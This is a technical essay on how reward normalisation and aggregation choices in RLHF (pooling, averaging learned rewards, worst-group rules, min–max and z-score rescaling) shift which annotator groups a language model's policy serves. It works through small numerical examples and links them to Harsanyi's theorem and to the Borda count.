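# How Normalisation Changes Which Groups a Language Model Serves

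## Groups, reward models and the scale that comparisons leave open

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, and then learns from human judgements which answers people prefer. The standard method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a numerical score. A training algorithm then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

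People disagree about what a good response is, and a single score has to settle each disagreement one way. One remedy is to sort people into groups, learn a separate reward model for each group, and combine the rewards to train one policy. Every reward scale has a unit, which fixes how much one point is worth, and a zero point, which fixes what outcome scores zero; Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both. Comparisons between responses only partly determine the unit and zero point. Normalisation is any step that fixes them, and it can move the policy towards one group or another even when nobody's preferences have changed. Some researchers average the group rewards as learned, and some rescale them first. Others train for whichever group is worst off, or for a compromise between that group and the average.

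### From pairwise choices to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a model it built shortly before ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers used about 33,000 prompts and broke each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36.

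Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each response has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another equals its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r gives

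P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. The difference between their rewards is the log-odds of the choice. Equal rewards mean an even split. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, one that leads by two points wins 88%, and one that leads by four points wins 98%.

In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present the formula as a random utility model: a person has a hidden reward for each response, random noise is added to each reward, and the person chooses the response with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the model gives the Bradley–Terry curve. Other distributions give other curves, so developers who assumed one of them would infer different rewards from the same choices.

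Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that makes the observed choices most probable. Developers do this by minimising the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ is the alternative. A reward model that puts the chosen response two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on that comparison, and one that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13. Rewards enter the loss only as differences.

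The last step trains the policy. Simply maximising the reward would be unwise, because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it has learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before reward training. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, they maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

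The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the log of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives a response and the probability that the reference model gives it, and average over the policy's responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets it chase reward. (Usage varies: Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity.)

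This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a widely used training method:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence. In practice training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows how a change to the reward affects it.

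### Why fit a reward for each group

Halpern and colleagues observe that the pipeline treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This may be close enough for some tasks. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When OpenAI split them into five sets and trained reward models on four sets at a time, the models' accuracy in predicting labellers' preferences fell only from 72.4% for those in the training data to 69.6% for those in the set left out. But the labellers had all passed the same screening test. Unless the five sets happened to follow a social divide, each also held a mixture of views, so this kind of test would miss a disagreement that existed within all five.

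Other research gives reason to expect such disagreements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about model behaviour are subjective and vary with context. It also cites research on text annotation in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

When groups do differ, a pooled reward, meaning one reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons together, blends their preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a group supplies a share η of the feedback, its choice probabilities enter the pooled probabilities with weight η, and minimising the loss steers the reward model towards that weighted mixture. The paper also proves that the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of the group's own reward is at least ε(1 − η)/4D. Here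 ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and D is an upper bound on the size of the numerical features from which the reward model computes its score. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The minimum error is therefore larger for a group that is smaller or more unusual.

In their film review example, the majority group wants positive sentiment and is indifferent to length, while the minority wants brevity and is indifferent to sentiment. A short, positive review would satisfy both groups, but the policy they trained on a single pooled reward produced highly positive text and ignored brevity altogether. The researchers constructed the two groups, so the result shows that pooling can leave a minority's preferences with no effect on the policy, but not how often this happens with real users.

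Fitting a pooled reward model also imposes a voting rule that nobody chose, before policy training begins. Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate against the alternatives in the data. Since the predicted rate rises with the response's own reward, the pooled reward ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. This rule is the Borda count. It favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses with intense but narrower support, and its ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data.

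Fitting a separate reward to each group makes the aggregation explicit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists methods that define the groups using demographic attributes, group memberships or other information about the annotator. Without group labels, developers can cluster annotators by their choices and fit one reward to each cluster. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes both this approach and the demographic one. Chakraborty and colleagues learn the groups and the rewards together, as a mixture of reward models, using expectation–maximisation. This procedure alternates between matching people to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to the people matched with it. With each method, the developer ends up with several scores for every response and a single policy to train.

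### The zero point and the unit

Adding ten points to every score in a group's reward model doesn't change the difference between any two responses' scores, so the choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula and the loss don't change either. We therefore can't distinguish the two versions from comparisons, however many we collect. The same is true if the amount added varies from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. In the formula for that policy, the shift multiplies the term for every response and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. This argument treats a whole response as one action. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large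 Language Models* that the cancellation fails when training assigns rewards to individual tokens or reasoning steps, because the shift then carries over into the value of later steps.

The zero point of a fitted reward model is therefore arbitrary, and developers often set it themselves. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward so that responses written by its labellers scored zero on average. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work centred the reward at zero for each prompt, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean.

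Changing the unit of reward does change the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by k turns the exponential term into exp(k · r / β), which has the same effect as dividing β by k. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, one scores a point higher, and β is 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards or halving β raises this to 88%. With a single reward model, choosing the unit is therefore another way to set the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) fixed both the zero and the unit by normalising its reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own outputs, to keep the scale consistent across training.

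Comparisons carry information about the unit of a group's reward scale, but not about its zero point. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling a group's rewards doubles the log-odds of each choice, so the unit is tied to how consistently people choose. Consistency is informative about the unit only if people's inconsistency follows the pattern the model assumes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that choices with this kind of noise reveal the size of reward differences, while choices without noise are compatible with any positive rescaling. Even when the unit can be recovered, consistency may not measure how much a group cares.

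Reward models built separately use different scales. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares six existing models that score generated video. Their native ranges differ, and even after all the scores were mapped onto a range from 1 to 5, two of the models gave most videos scores near the bottom and two others gave many videos scores near the top. These models score video quality and do not represent groups of people, but the comparison shows that a point from one reward model may not equal a point from another.

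### Two groups and three responses

In a small example, two groups with equal weight score three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Group 1 scores them 6, 4 and 0, and group 2 scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the groups rank the responses in opposite orders. The example has no KL penalty, so the policy can put all its probability on whatever the rule recommends.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average as learned | Average, each group rescaled to 0–1 | Average, group 2 multiplied by five |
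|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | **3** | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | **0.58** | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | **5** |

Averaging the scores as learned selects A, group 1's favourite. Group 1's scores span six points and group 2's only two, so group 1 affects the average more even though the two groups have equal weights. Rescaling each group's scores to the range from 0 to 1 removes this difference, and averaging then selects B, which is neither group's favourite or last choice. If group 2's learned scores are instead multiplied by five, they span ten points, and averaging selects C.

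Each group's ranking stays the same across the table. The outcome depends only on k, the factor that multiplies group 2's scores. A has the highest average if k is below 2, B if k is between 2 and 4, and C if k is above 4. Rescaling to a common range corresponds to k = 3, which gives B.

A pooled reward would not have reproduced the first of these averages. If both groups follow the Bradley–Terry model and supply equal numbers of comparisons, group 1 chooses A over C 99.8% of the time and group 2 does so 12% of the time. The pooled data then favour A by only 56% to 44%, a difference of 0.23 in log-odds, whereas the averaged rewards put A two points ahead. Group 1's strong preference counts for much less in the pooled data than in the averaged rewards because pooling averages probabilities, which cannot exceed one however strong the preference is.

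The worst-group rule, which maximises the expected score of whichever group does worse, gives yet another answer. A gives group 2 nothing, C gives group 1 nothing, and B gives the groups 4 and 1 points, so the best single response is B, with one point for the worse-off group. A lottery can do better, and it is an ordinary policy for a language model, which samples its responses. If the policy produces B with probability p and C otherwise, group 1 expects 4p points and group 2 expects p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. These are equal at p = 0.4, so the policy produces B 40% of the time and C 60%, and each group expects 1.6 points.

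No other lottery gives the worse-off group a higher score. If we weight group 1's scores by 0.2 and group 2's by 0.8, the weighted averages for A, B and C are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.6, so no lottery over the three can average more than 1.6. The worse-off group's score can't exceed that average, so it can't exceed 1.6 either. Both groups get 1.6 points here, but this equality is odd because 1.6 is most of group 2's maximum of two points and only about a quarter of group 1's maximum of six.

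### Shifts, units and weights

The example follows from a line of algebra. Let the groups have weights w₁ and w₂, and suppose someone changes the two scales, replacing r₁ by a₁r₁ + c₁ and r₂ by a₂r₂ + c₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive. The weighted average becomes

a₁w₁ · r₁ + a₂w₂ · r₂ + (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂).

The bracket is the same number for every response, so it doesn't affect which response comes first. It also doesn't affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because Z(x) cancels it. When rewards are averaged across groups, shifts of the zero point therefore change neither outcome, even if each group's shift is different.

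The factors a₁ and a₂ remain, and they multiply the groups' scores just as the weights do, so changing a group's unit has the same effect as changing its weight. Dividing the two groups' scores by their ranges, 6 and 2, is equivalent to weighting the original scores one to three, and multiplying group 2's scores by five is equivalent to weighting them one to five. Each group's influence therefore depends on both its weight and its unit, and a developer who reports only that the weights are equal has left out the units.

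With the KL penalty back in place, changing group 2's unit by a factor of five makes the policy lean towards that group and also move further from the reference model. The sum of the effective weights rises from 1 to 3, which acts like dividing β by three. To change only the balance between the groups, a developer would have to raise β to compensate.

The worst-group rule maximises the smaller of a₁E[r₁] + c₁ and a₂E[r₂] + c₂. A shift that both groups share still has no effect on the choice, but separate shifts matter because they help decide which group counts as worse off. If group 2's scores all rise by six points, a change that no comparison could detect, response A gives both groups six points and the rule now picks A outright. Separate changes of unit also matter. When group 2's original scores are multiplied by five, the best lottery gives A one time in seven and B the rest of the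 time, and C drops out, even though the average would pick it on that scale.

The worst-group rule also implies weights for the groups. On the original scales, the lottery it chooses maximises a weighted average with weights 0.2 and 0.8, the same weights used to prove that lottery optimal. The developer never set these weights, which follow from the two scales. After the six-point shift, justifying the rule's choice by a weighted average requires a weight of at least one third on group 1.

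## The case for averaging rewards on their learned scale

The argument for averaging group rewards as learned is that preference intensity should count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

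Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the reward by one point for each person in the richer 80% and raises it by ten points for each person in the poorer 20%. The average reward rises by 1.2 points, so averaging favours mentioning the grant. Rescaling each group's rewards to the range from 0 to 1 would make the loss and the gain equal in size, and the average would then favour leaving the grant out because the richer group is larger. Anyone who thinks the grant belongs in the answer therefore has a reason not to rescale, provided that the ten points reflect a greater need.

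### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies if we let groups take the place of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises:

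- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. It is then possible to give every outcome a number so that the person ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average.
- The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for everyone together, satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the strong ex ante Pareto principle.)

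From these premises it follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof with almost no mathematics. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so a coconut scores zero for each. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a good fruit either way, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that the value of the outcome in which both do well equals the sum of the values of the two outcomes in which only one does. When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall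 ranking has to follow hers, so the value of her fruit is her utility times a constant. The same is true for Bob, so the overall value is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The theorem counts against the worst-group rule. With the three responses of the previous section, that rule gave response B one point and C none, but gave a lottery between them 1.6 points. An expected-utility ranking cannot place a lottery above both of the outcomes it mixes, so a defender of the worst-group rule must reject the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility, as some philosophers and economists do. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin between two people can be fairer than giving the good to either of them outright. Others reject the Pareto principle. Greaves cites the argument that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts, and an annotator's choice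 between two responses may well express both.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, even if we grant all its premises. Multiplying Ann's utilities by five doesn't change her ranking of lotteries, so we can't use the ranking to decide which version to add to Bob's. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, any set of weights can be absorbed into the choice of units. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, and mentions later theorems that add an axiom of anonymity to get equal weights. In the three-response example, A, B and C each came first for some range of k, the factor that multiplied group 2's scores, and every value in those ranges satisfies Harsanyi's premises.

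Learned rewards are also a different kind of quantity from Harsanyi's utilities, which come from choices between lotteries. If Ann is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the other two. Annotators compare single responses, and the Bradley–Terry model infers the distance between two rewards from how consistently annotators prefer one response to the other. The two methods may not place the strawberry at the same point.

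The theorem therefore supports averaging rewards as learned only if we assume that reward differences match utility differences within each group, and that one point of reward represents the same amount of utility for every group. The second assumption would hold if everyone's choices were equally noisy relative to what they care about.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give another argument for a weighted sum. They prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way of combining group rewards that produces the same ranking of responses for every set of rewards that fits the choice data. This rules out the worst-group rule, whose choice can change when the groups' zero points shift separately, as the previous section showed. It also rules out Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards.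 The researchers then weight each person equally, arguing that any other choice would need a strong justification.

The proof assumes that the same known curve turns reward differences into choice probabilities for every group, which fixes the unit of reward. If the amount of noise could differ between groups, each group's unit would be arbitrary as well as its zero, and the average would fail the test too. The result is therefore a good argument against rules that depend on an arbitrary zero, but it assumes, without showing, that the learned units are comparable.

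### Two procedures called averaging

Developers can average preferences either by fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons or by fitting separate reward models and averaging their scores. The two procedures can favour different responses even with unlimited data.

Take one pair of responses, X and Y. Let η_g be group g's share of the comparisons and p_g the probability that its members choose X. If the pooled model predicts X with probability q, its expected loss is

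−[p̄ log q + (1 − p̄) log(1 − q)], where p̄ = Σ η_g p_g.

The derivative with respect to q is (q − p̄) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p̄, the size-weighted mixture from the previous section. Pooling therefore averages the groups' probabilities. A separate model for group g instead learns the reward difference log(p_g / (1 − p_g)), so averaging across groups gives a weighted average of log-odds, Σ η_g log(p_g / (1 − p_g)).

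Now let 80% of people choose X over Y with probability 0.65, and let the other 20% choose it with probability 0.01.

| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing X | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.522 | X |
| Reward difference, X minus Y | 0.62 | −4.60 | −0.42 | Y |

When β is 1 and the reference model gives X and Y equal probability, the policy trained on the pooled reward produces X 52% of the time, compared with 40% for the policy trained on the averaged rewards.

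Even a stronger preference among the minority could not change the pooled result, because the pooled probability of X would fall only to 0.520 if the minority never chose it. A small change in a group's reward difference changes its choice probability by a factor of p(1 − p), which is 0.23 for the majority here and 0.01 for the minority. Per person, pooling is therefore about 23 times more sensitive to the majority's intensity than to the minority's. Pooling is itself a form of normalisation, because it compresses strong preferences before adding them up.

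When every group's preferences are mild, the compression hardly matters. If the minority chose X with probability 0.30 instead of 0.01, the pooled probability would be 0.580, and the averaged reward difference would correspond to a probability of 0.581.

Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, say a single reward model produces a "majoritarian compromise". That fits the example, but the majority's choice doesn't always win under pooling. If the 80% chose X with probability 0.55, the pooled probability would be 0.442 and Y would win. Intensity counts under pooling, up to a limit. It counts for even less if developers first replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do. A 52–48 split then looks the same as unanimity, and the fitted reward ranks responses by how many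 pairwise majority votes they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule.

One drawback of averaging log-odds is that the result depends on very rare choices. If the minority chose X once in a thousand comparisons instead of once in a hundred, the averaged difference would move from −0.42 to −0.89, so a handful of annotators could double it. Another is that a group could gain influence by answering more uniformly than its members really feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling already gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

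The result also depends on where developers draw the boundaries between groups. Suppose the 80% majority contains two camps. About 65% of its members choose X 99% of the time, and the rest choose it 1% of the time. The majority still chooses X with probability 0.65. If we fit three reward models instead of two, the averaged difference becomes +0.21 and X wins, while the pooled probability stays at 0.522. A group's reward model is itself a pooled reward for its members, so averaging across groups avoids the compression between groups but not within them.

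### The Borda count as a change of scale

Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not in general a Bradley–Terry model, so with more than two responses, a single reward usually can't match the mixture on every pair. In the pooled data from the earlier example, response A leads B by 0.30 in log-odds and B leads C by 0.51. A single reward would have to put A ahead of C by the sum, 0.81, but A leads C by only 0.23 in the data. The fitted reward is a compromise that ranks responses by their Borda count, introduced in the previous section.

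Siththaranjan and colleagues connected this result to RLHF and showed how it changes the scale. In their model, each person always chooses the response with the higher utility, and people differ because of hidden context, such as income, that the reward model isn't given. A response's Borda count then equals its average percentile across people, where each percentile is its rank among that person's utilities for all responses. A person's favourite gets the same percentile whether it leads by one point or by a hundred. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less than they would in an average of the utilities themselves.

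The two rankings sometimes agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, given a mild condition on the distribution. The Pell Grant case does not meet these conditions because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content. They also prove that the rankings can differ even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

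No algorithm can determine from anonymous comparisons alone how strongly each group prefers its choice. If 60% of people choose one response and 40% choose the other, the data are the same whether the 40% care as much as the 60% or ten times as much. Averaging therefore needs some information about who made which choice.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type scores short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, another scores them 4, 1 and 0, and the third scores them 0, 1 and 0. Pooling ranks medium summaries first, although no type feels strongly about them and they average 1 point, while short and long ones each average 1.33. Medium beats each of the others by only 50.3% to 49.7%, so a policy trained on the pooled reward would barely favour it.

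Researchers found a larger discrepancy in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people in neither party as three groups and estimated a reward for each possible answer from each group's responses. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average reward favoured "not at all likely", which was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people in neither party. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed the Borda winner, but the average reward does not depend on this frequency.

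The researchers picked this question from many, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The rewards also came from the share of each group that gave each answer, so a large reward difference shows that a group's members agreed with one another, not that each of them cared a great deal.

### What the majority's size explains

Lemma 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues, given in the previous section, shows that pooling produces an error of at least ε(1 − η)/4D in the reward's parameters for a minority. With two groups, the pooled choice probability differs from the minority's by 1 − η times the distance between the groups, which in the 80–20 example is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. If the reward is a linear function of features no larger than D, moving the parameters by one unit can change a choice probability by at most 4D in their analysis, so the parameters must differ by at least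 0.512/4D. The lemma assumes unlimited data and a single reward that reproduces the mixture exactly. The example with A, B and C shows that such a reward does not always exist.

Their Theorem 1 carries the result over to the policy. It defines a group's alignment gap as the value of the group's own optimal policy minus the value of the policy trained on the pooled reward, with both values measured by the group's own reward less the KL penalty. The theorem states that

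alignment gap ≥ λ · ε(1 − η) / (64 β² L D²),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the reward model's features. L equals 1/c, on the assumption that the policy gives every response a probability of at least c.

The proof doesn't support a bound of this size. Its last step substitutes Lemma 1 into a squared distance but leaves out the square, which would turn 0.512 into 0.26 in the example. An earlier step drops the term Z(x), which cancels arbitrary shifts in the reward, from the formula for the optimal policy. The gap is still positive whenever the pooled reward leads to a policy other than the group's optimal one, because a group has only one optimal policy under a KL penalty. But no single policy can be optimal for two groups whose optimal policies differ, whether the developer pools the data, averages separate rewards or applies the worst-group rule. The "impossibility"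 is therefore not an objection to averaging separate rewards in particular.

The experiments give a better idea of how large the effect can be. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred ones that only a PhD student in the field could. They then fitted a single reward model at different ratios of majority to minority users and measured how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

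| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean | Mean weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The paper reports total accuracy as the unweighted mean across groups, so the total falls too. When the groups are weighted by size, total accuracy is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, and only the minority loses accuracy.

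The researchers varied the ratio of users and kept the two annotation prompts fixed, so the fall reflects group size. Three quarters of the fall occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. The mixture formula predicts roughly this pattern for two equally consistent groups with opposite preferences, because as soon as one group outnumbers the other, it decides every contested pair, and further growth changes little.

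Scale would affect where that point lies. With a 2:1 majority, a minority that chose X only 1% of the time would outweigh a majority that chose it up to 74% of the time. With a 10:1 majority, the same minority could outweigh only a majority that chose X less than 55% of the time. Measuring this effect would require holding the ratio fixed and varying how consistently one group chooses, which this experiment didn't do.

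Group size explains less of the result in the film review experiment described earlier. The majority supplied 80% of the data and had no preference about length. If length and sentiment were unrelated, the shorter review should have won about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward should still have weakly favoured brevity. Something other than the groups' relative sizes must have led the policy to ignore brevity, perhaps that longer reviews had more room for positive language.

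*The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports a more recent test with less artificial groups. It used digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real users. The standard pooled reward disagreed with population-level preferences 12% of the time, against 8% for a reward fitted with a different loss. Both figures are for the population as a whole, so they don't show whether pooling serves minorities worse.

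## The case for giving every group's reward the same spread

Developers who average groups' learned rewards without rescaling them assume that one point is worth the same to every group. If nobody can justify that assumption, a group whose rewards happen to cover a wide range gains influence for no good reason. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, note that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as Bob's between beer and vodka.

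Averaging still needs some unit. One proposal is to choose units that give every group's rewards the same spread across responses, so that a group's influence depends only on its weight. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, call this principle "proportional say". They wanted to train agents that act on several moral theories at once, weighting each theory by its credence, the degree of belief that it is correct. If one theory's outcomes are measured in utils and another's in micro-utils, a credence-weighted sum gives far too much influence to the theory with the smaller unit. Combining groups' rewards is the same kind of problem, with groups in place of theories and group weights in place of credences.

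Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, study the extreme case, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes dominates the agent's behaviour. A theory with 1% of the credence and scores that span 1,000 points can outweigh a theory with 99% of the credence and scores that span ten. They propose replacing the weighted average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops extreme scores before averaging. Either would reduce the fanatical theory's influence, but a median still needs comparable scales because it ranks one theory's scores against another's.

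The principle applies only where there is no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman follow MacAskill in first adding up the theories that share a scale, then treating the total as a single theory alongside those that can't be compared. A developer could likewise average the rewards of groups that share a unit without rescaling them, and rescale only between groups that have no common unit.

### Range or variance

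Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) set them with a rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, then adds them up. They derive the rule from a weakened version of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that if a voting rule never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another, and its choice between two options never depends on what else is available, then one voter dictates the outcome. The second condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, also prevents the rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dhillon and Mertens's main change is to drop that restriction, and they show that relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

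Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue against earlier statistical methods and in favour of giving everyone's utilities the same variance. In their abstract, they claim that variance is the measure that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". Two groups' scores can have the same range but different variances. Suppose one group scores a single response 1 and 99 others 0, while another scores 50 responses 1 and 50 responses 0. Both ranges are 1. If we draw two responses at random, with replacement, the first group cares which one it gets about 2% of the time, and the second group cares half the time. The variance of a group's scores is half the average squared gap between two random responses, so it reflects this difference. Equalising the variance would multiply the first group's scores by about five relative to the second's.

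Ecoffet and Lehman derive a form of variance normalisation from a voting scheme. They give each theory the same budget for votes for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of it. In the version they call Nash voting, votes can be tactical, and this can rule out any action that is no theory's favourite, even if it is a good compromise. Response B in the three-response example would be ruled out this way. They therefore require each theory's votes to match its real preferences up to a change of unit and zero point, and prove that variance normalisation follows under certain assumptions.

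If a vote costs its square, giving every group the same voting budget gives their rescaled scores the same spread. Suppose a group casts the vote a · r(y) + b on each of n responses, where r(y) is its score for response y. For any a, the total cost is lowest when b makes the votes average zero, and it then equals a²nσ², where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The largest a within a group's budget is therefore proportional to 1/σ. If votes instead cost their absolute size, a is inversely proportional to the scores' average distance from the median, and if the only rule is a cap on the largest vote, a is inversely proportional to the range. Equal say is therefore compatible with several ways of rescaling. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that their joint search for a principled method produced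 no clear winner.

### What rescaling does to the weights

Developers use two common formulas. Min–max rescaling replaces group g's score for a response with

(r_g(y) − min r_g) / (max r_g − min r_g),

so that its scores run from 0 to 1. Z-scoring uses

(r_g(y) − μ_g) / σ_g,

where μ_g is the mean of the group's scores and σ_g is their standard deviation. Frozen normalisation applies either formula with statistics that the developer computes once, usually on responses from the reference model, and then keeps for the whole of training.

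If the groups have weights w_g, the average of their z-scores is

Σ w_g (r_g(y) − μ_g) / σ_g = Σ (w_g / σ_g) r_g(y) − a constant.

Subtracting each group's mean shifts every response's average by the same constant, so it doesn't change which response comes first. Z-scoring and then averaging therefore gives the same ranking as averaging the original scores with each group's weight divided by its standard deviation. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent follows this rule, with credences as the weights. In the three-response example, the groups start with equal weights, but dividing by the standard deviations makes their weights very different.

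| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C | 6, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Range | 6 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.49 | 0.82 |
| Weight on the original scale after min–max rescaling | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Weight on the original scale after z-scoring | 0.247 | 0.753 |

With the weights from z-scoring, A, B and C average 1.48, 1.74 and 1.51 points, so B wins, as it did after min–max rescaling.

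The two formulas give the same balance between the groups but differ in how strongly the policy favours high-reward responses. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives the three responses equal probability. When trained on the average of the rewards as learned, the optimal policy produces A 57% of the time, B 35% and C 8%. After min–max rescaling, it produces B 35% of the time and the other two 32% each, because dividing by 6 and 2 shrinks the rewards so much that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. After z-scoring, it produces B 38% of the time. Min–max rescaling here acts like tripling β, and z-scoring like raising it by 23%.

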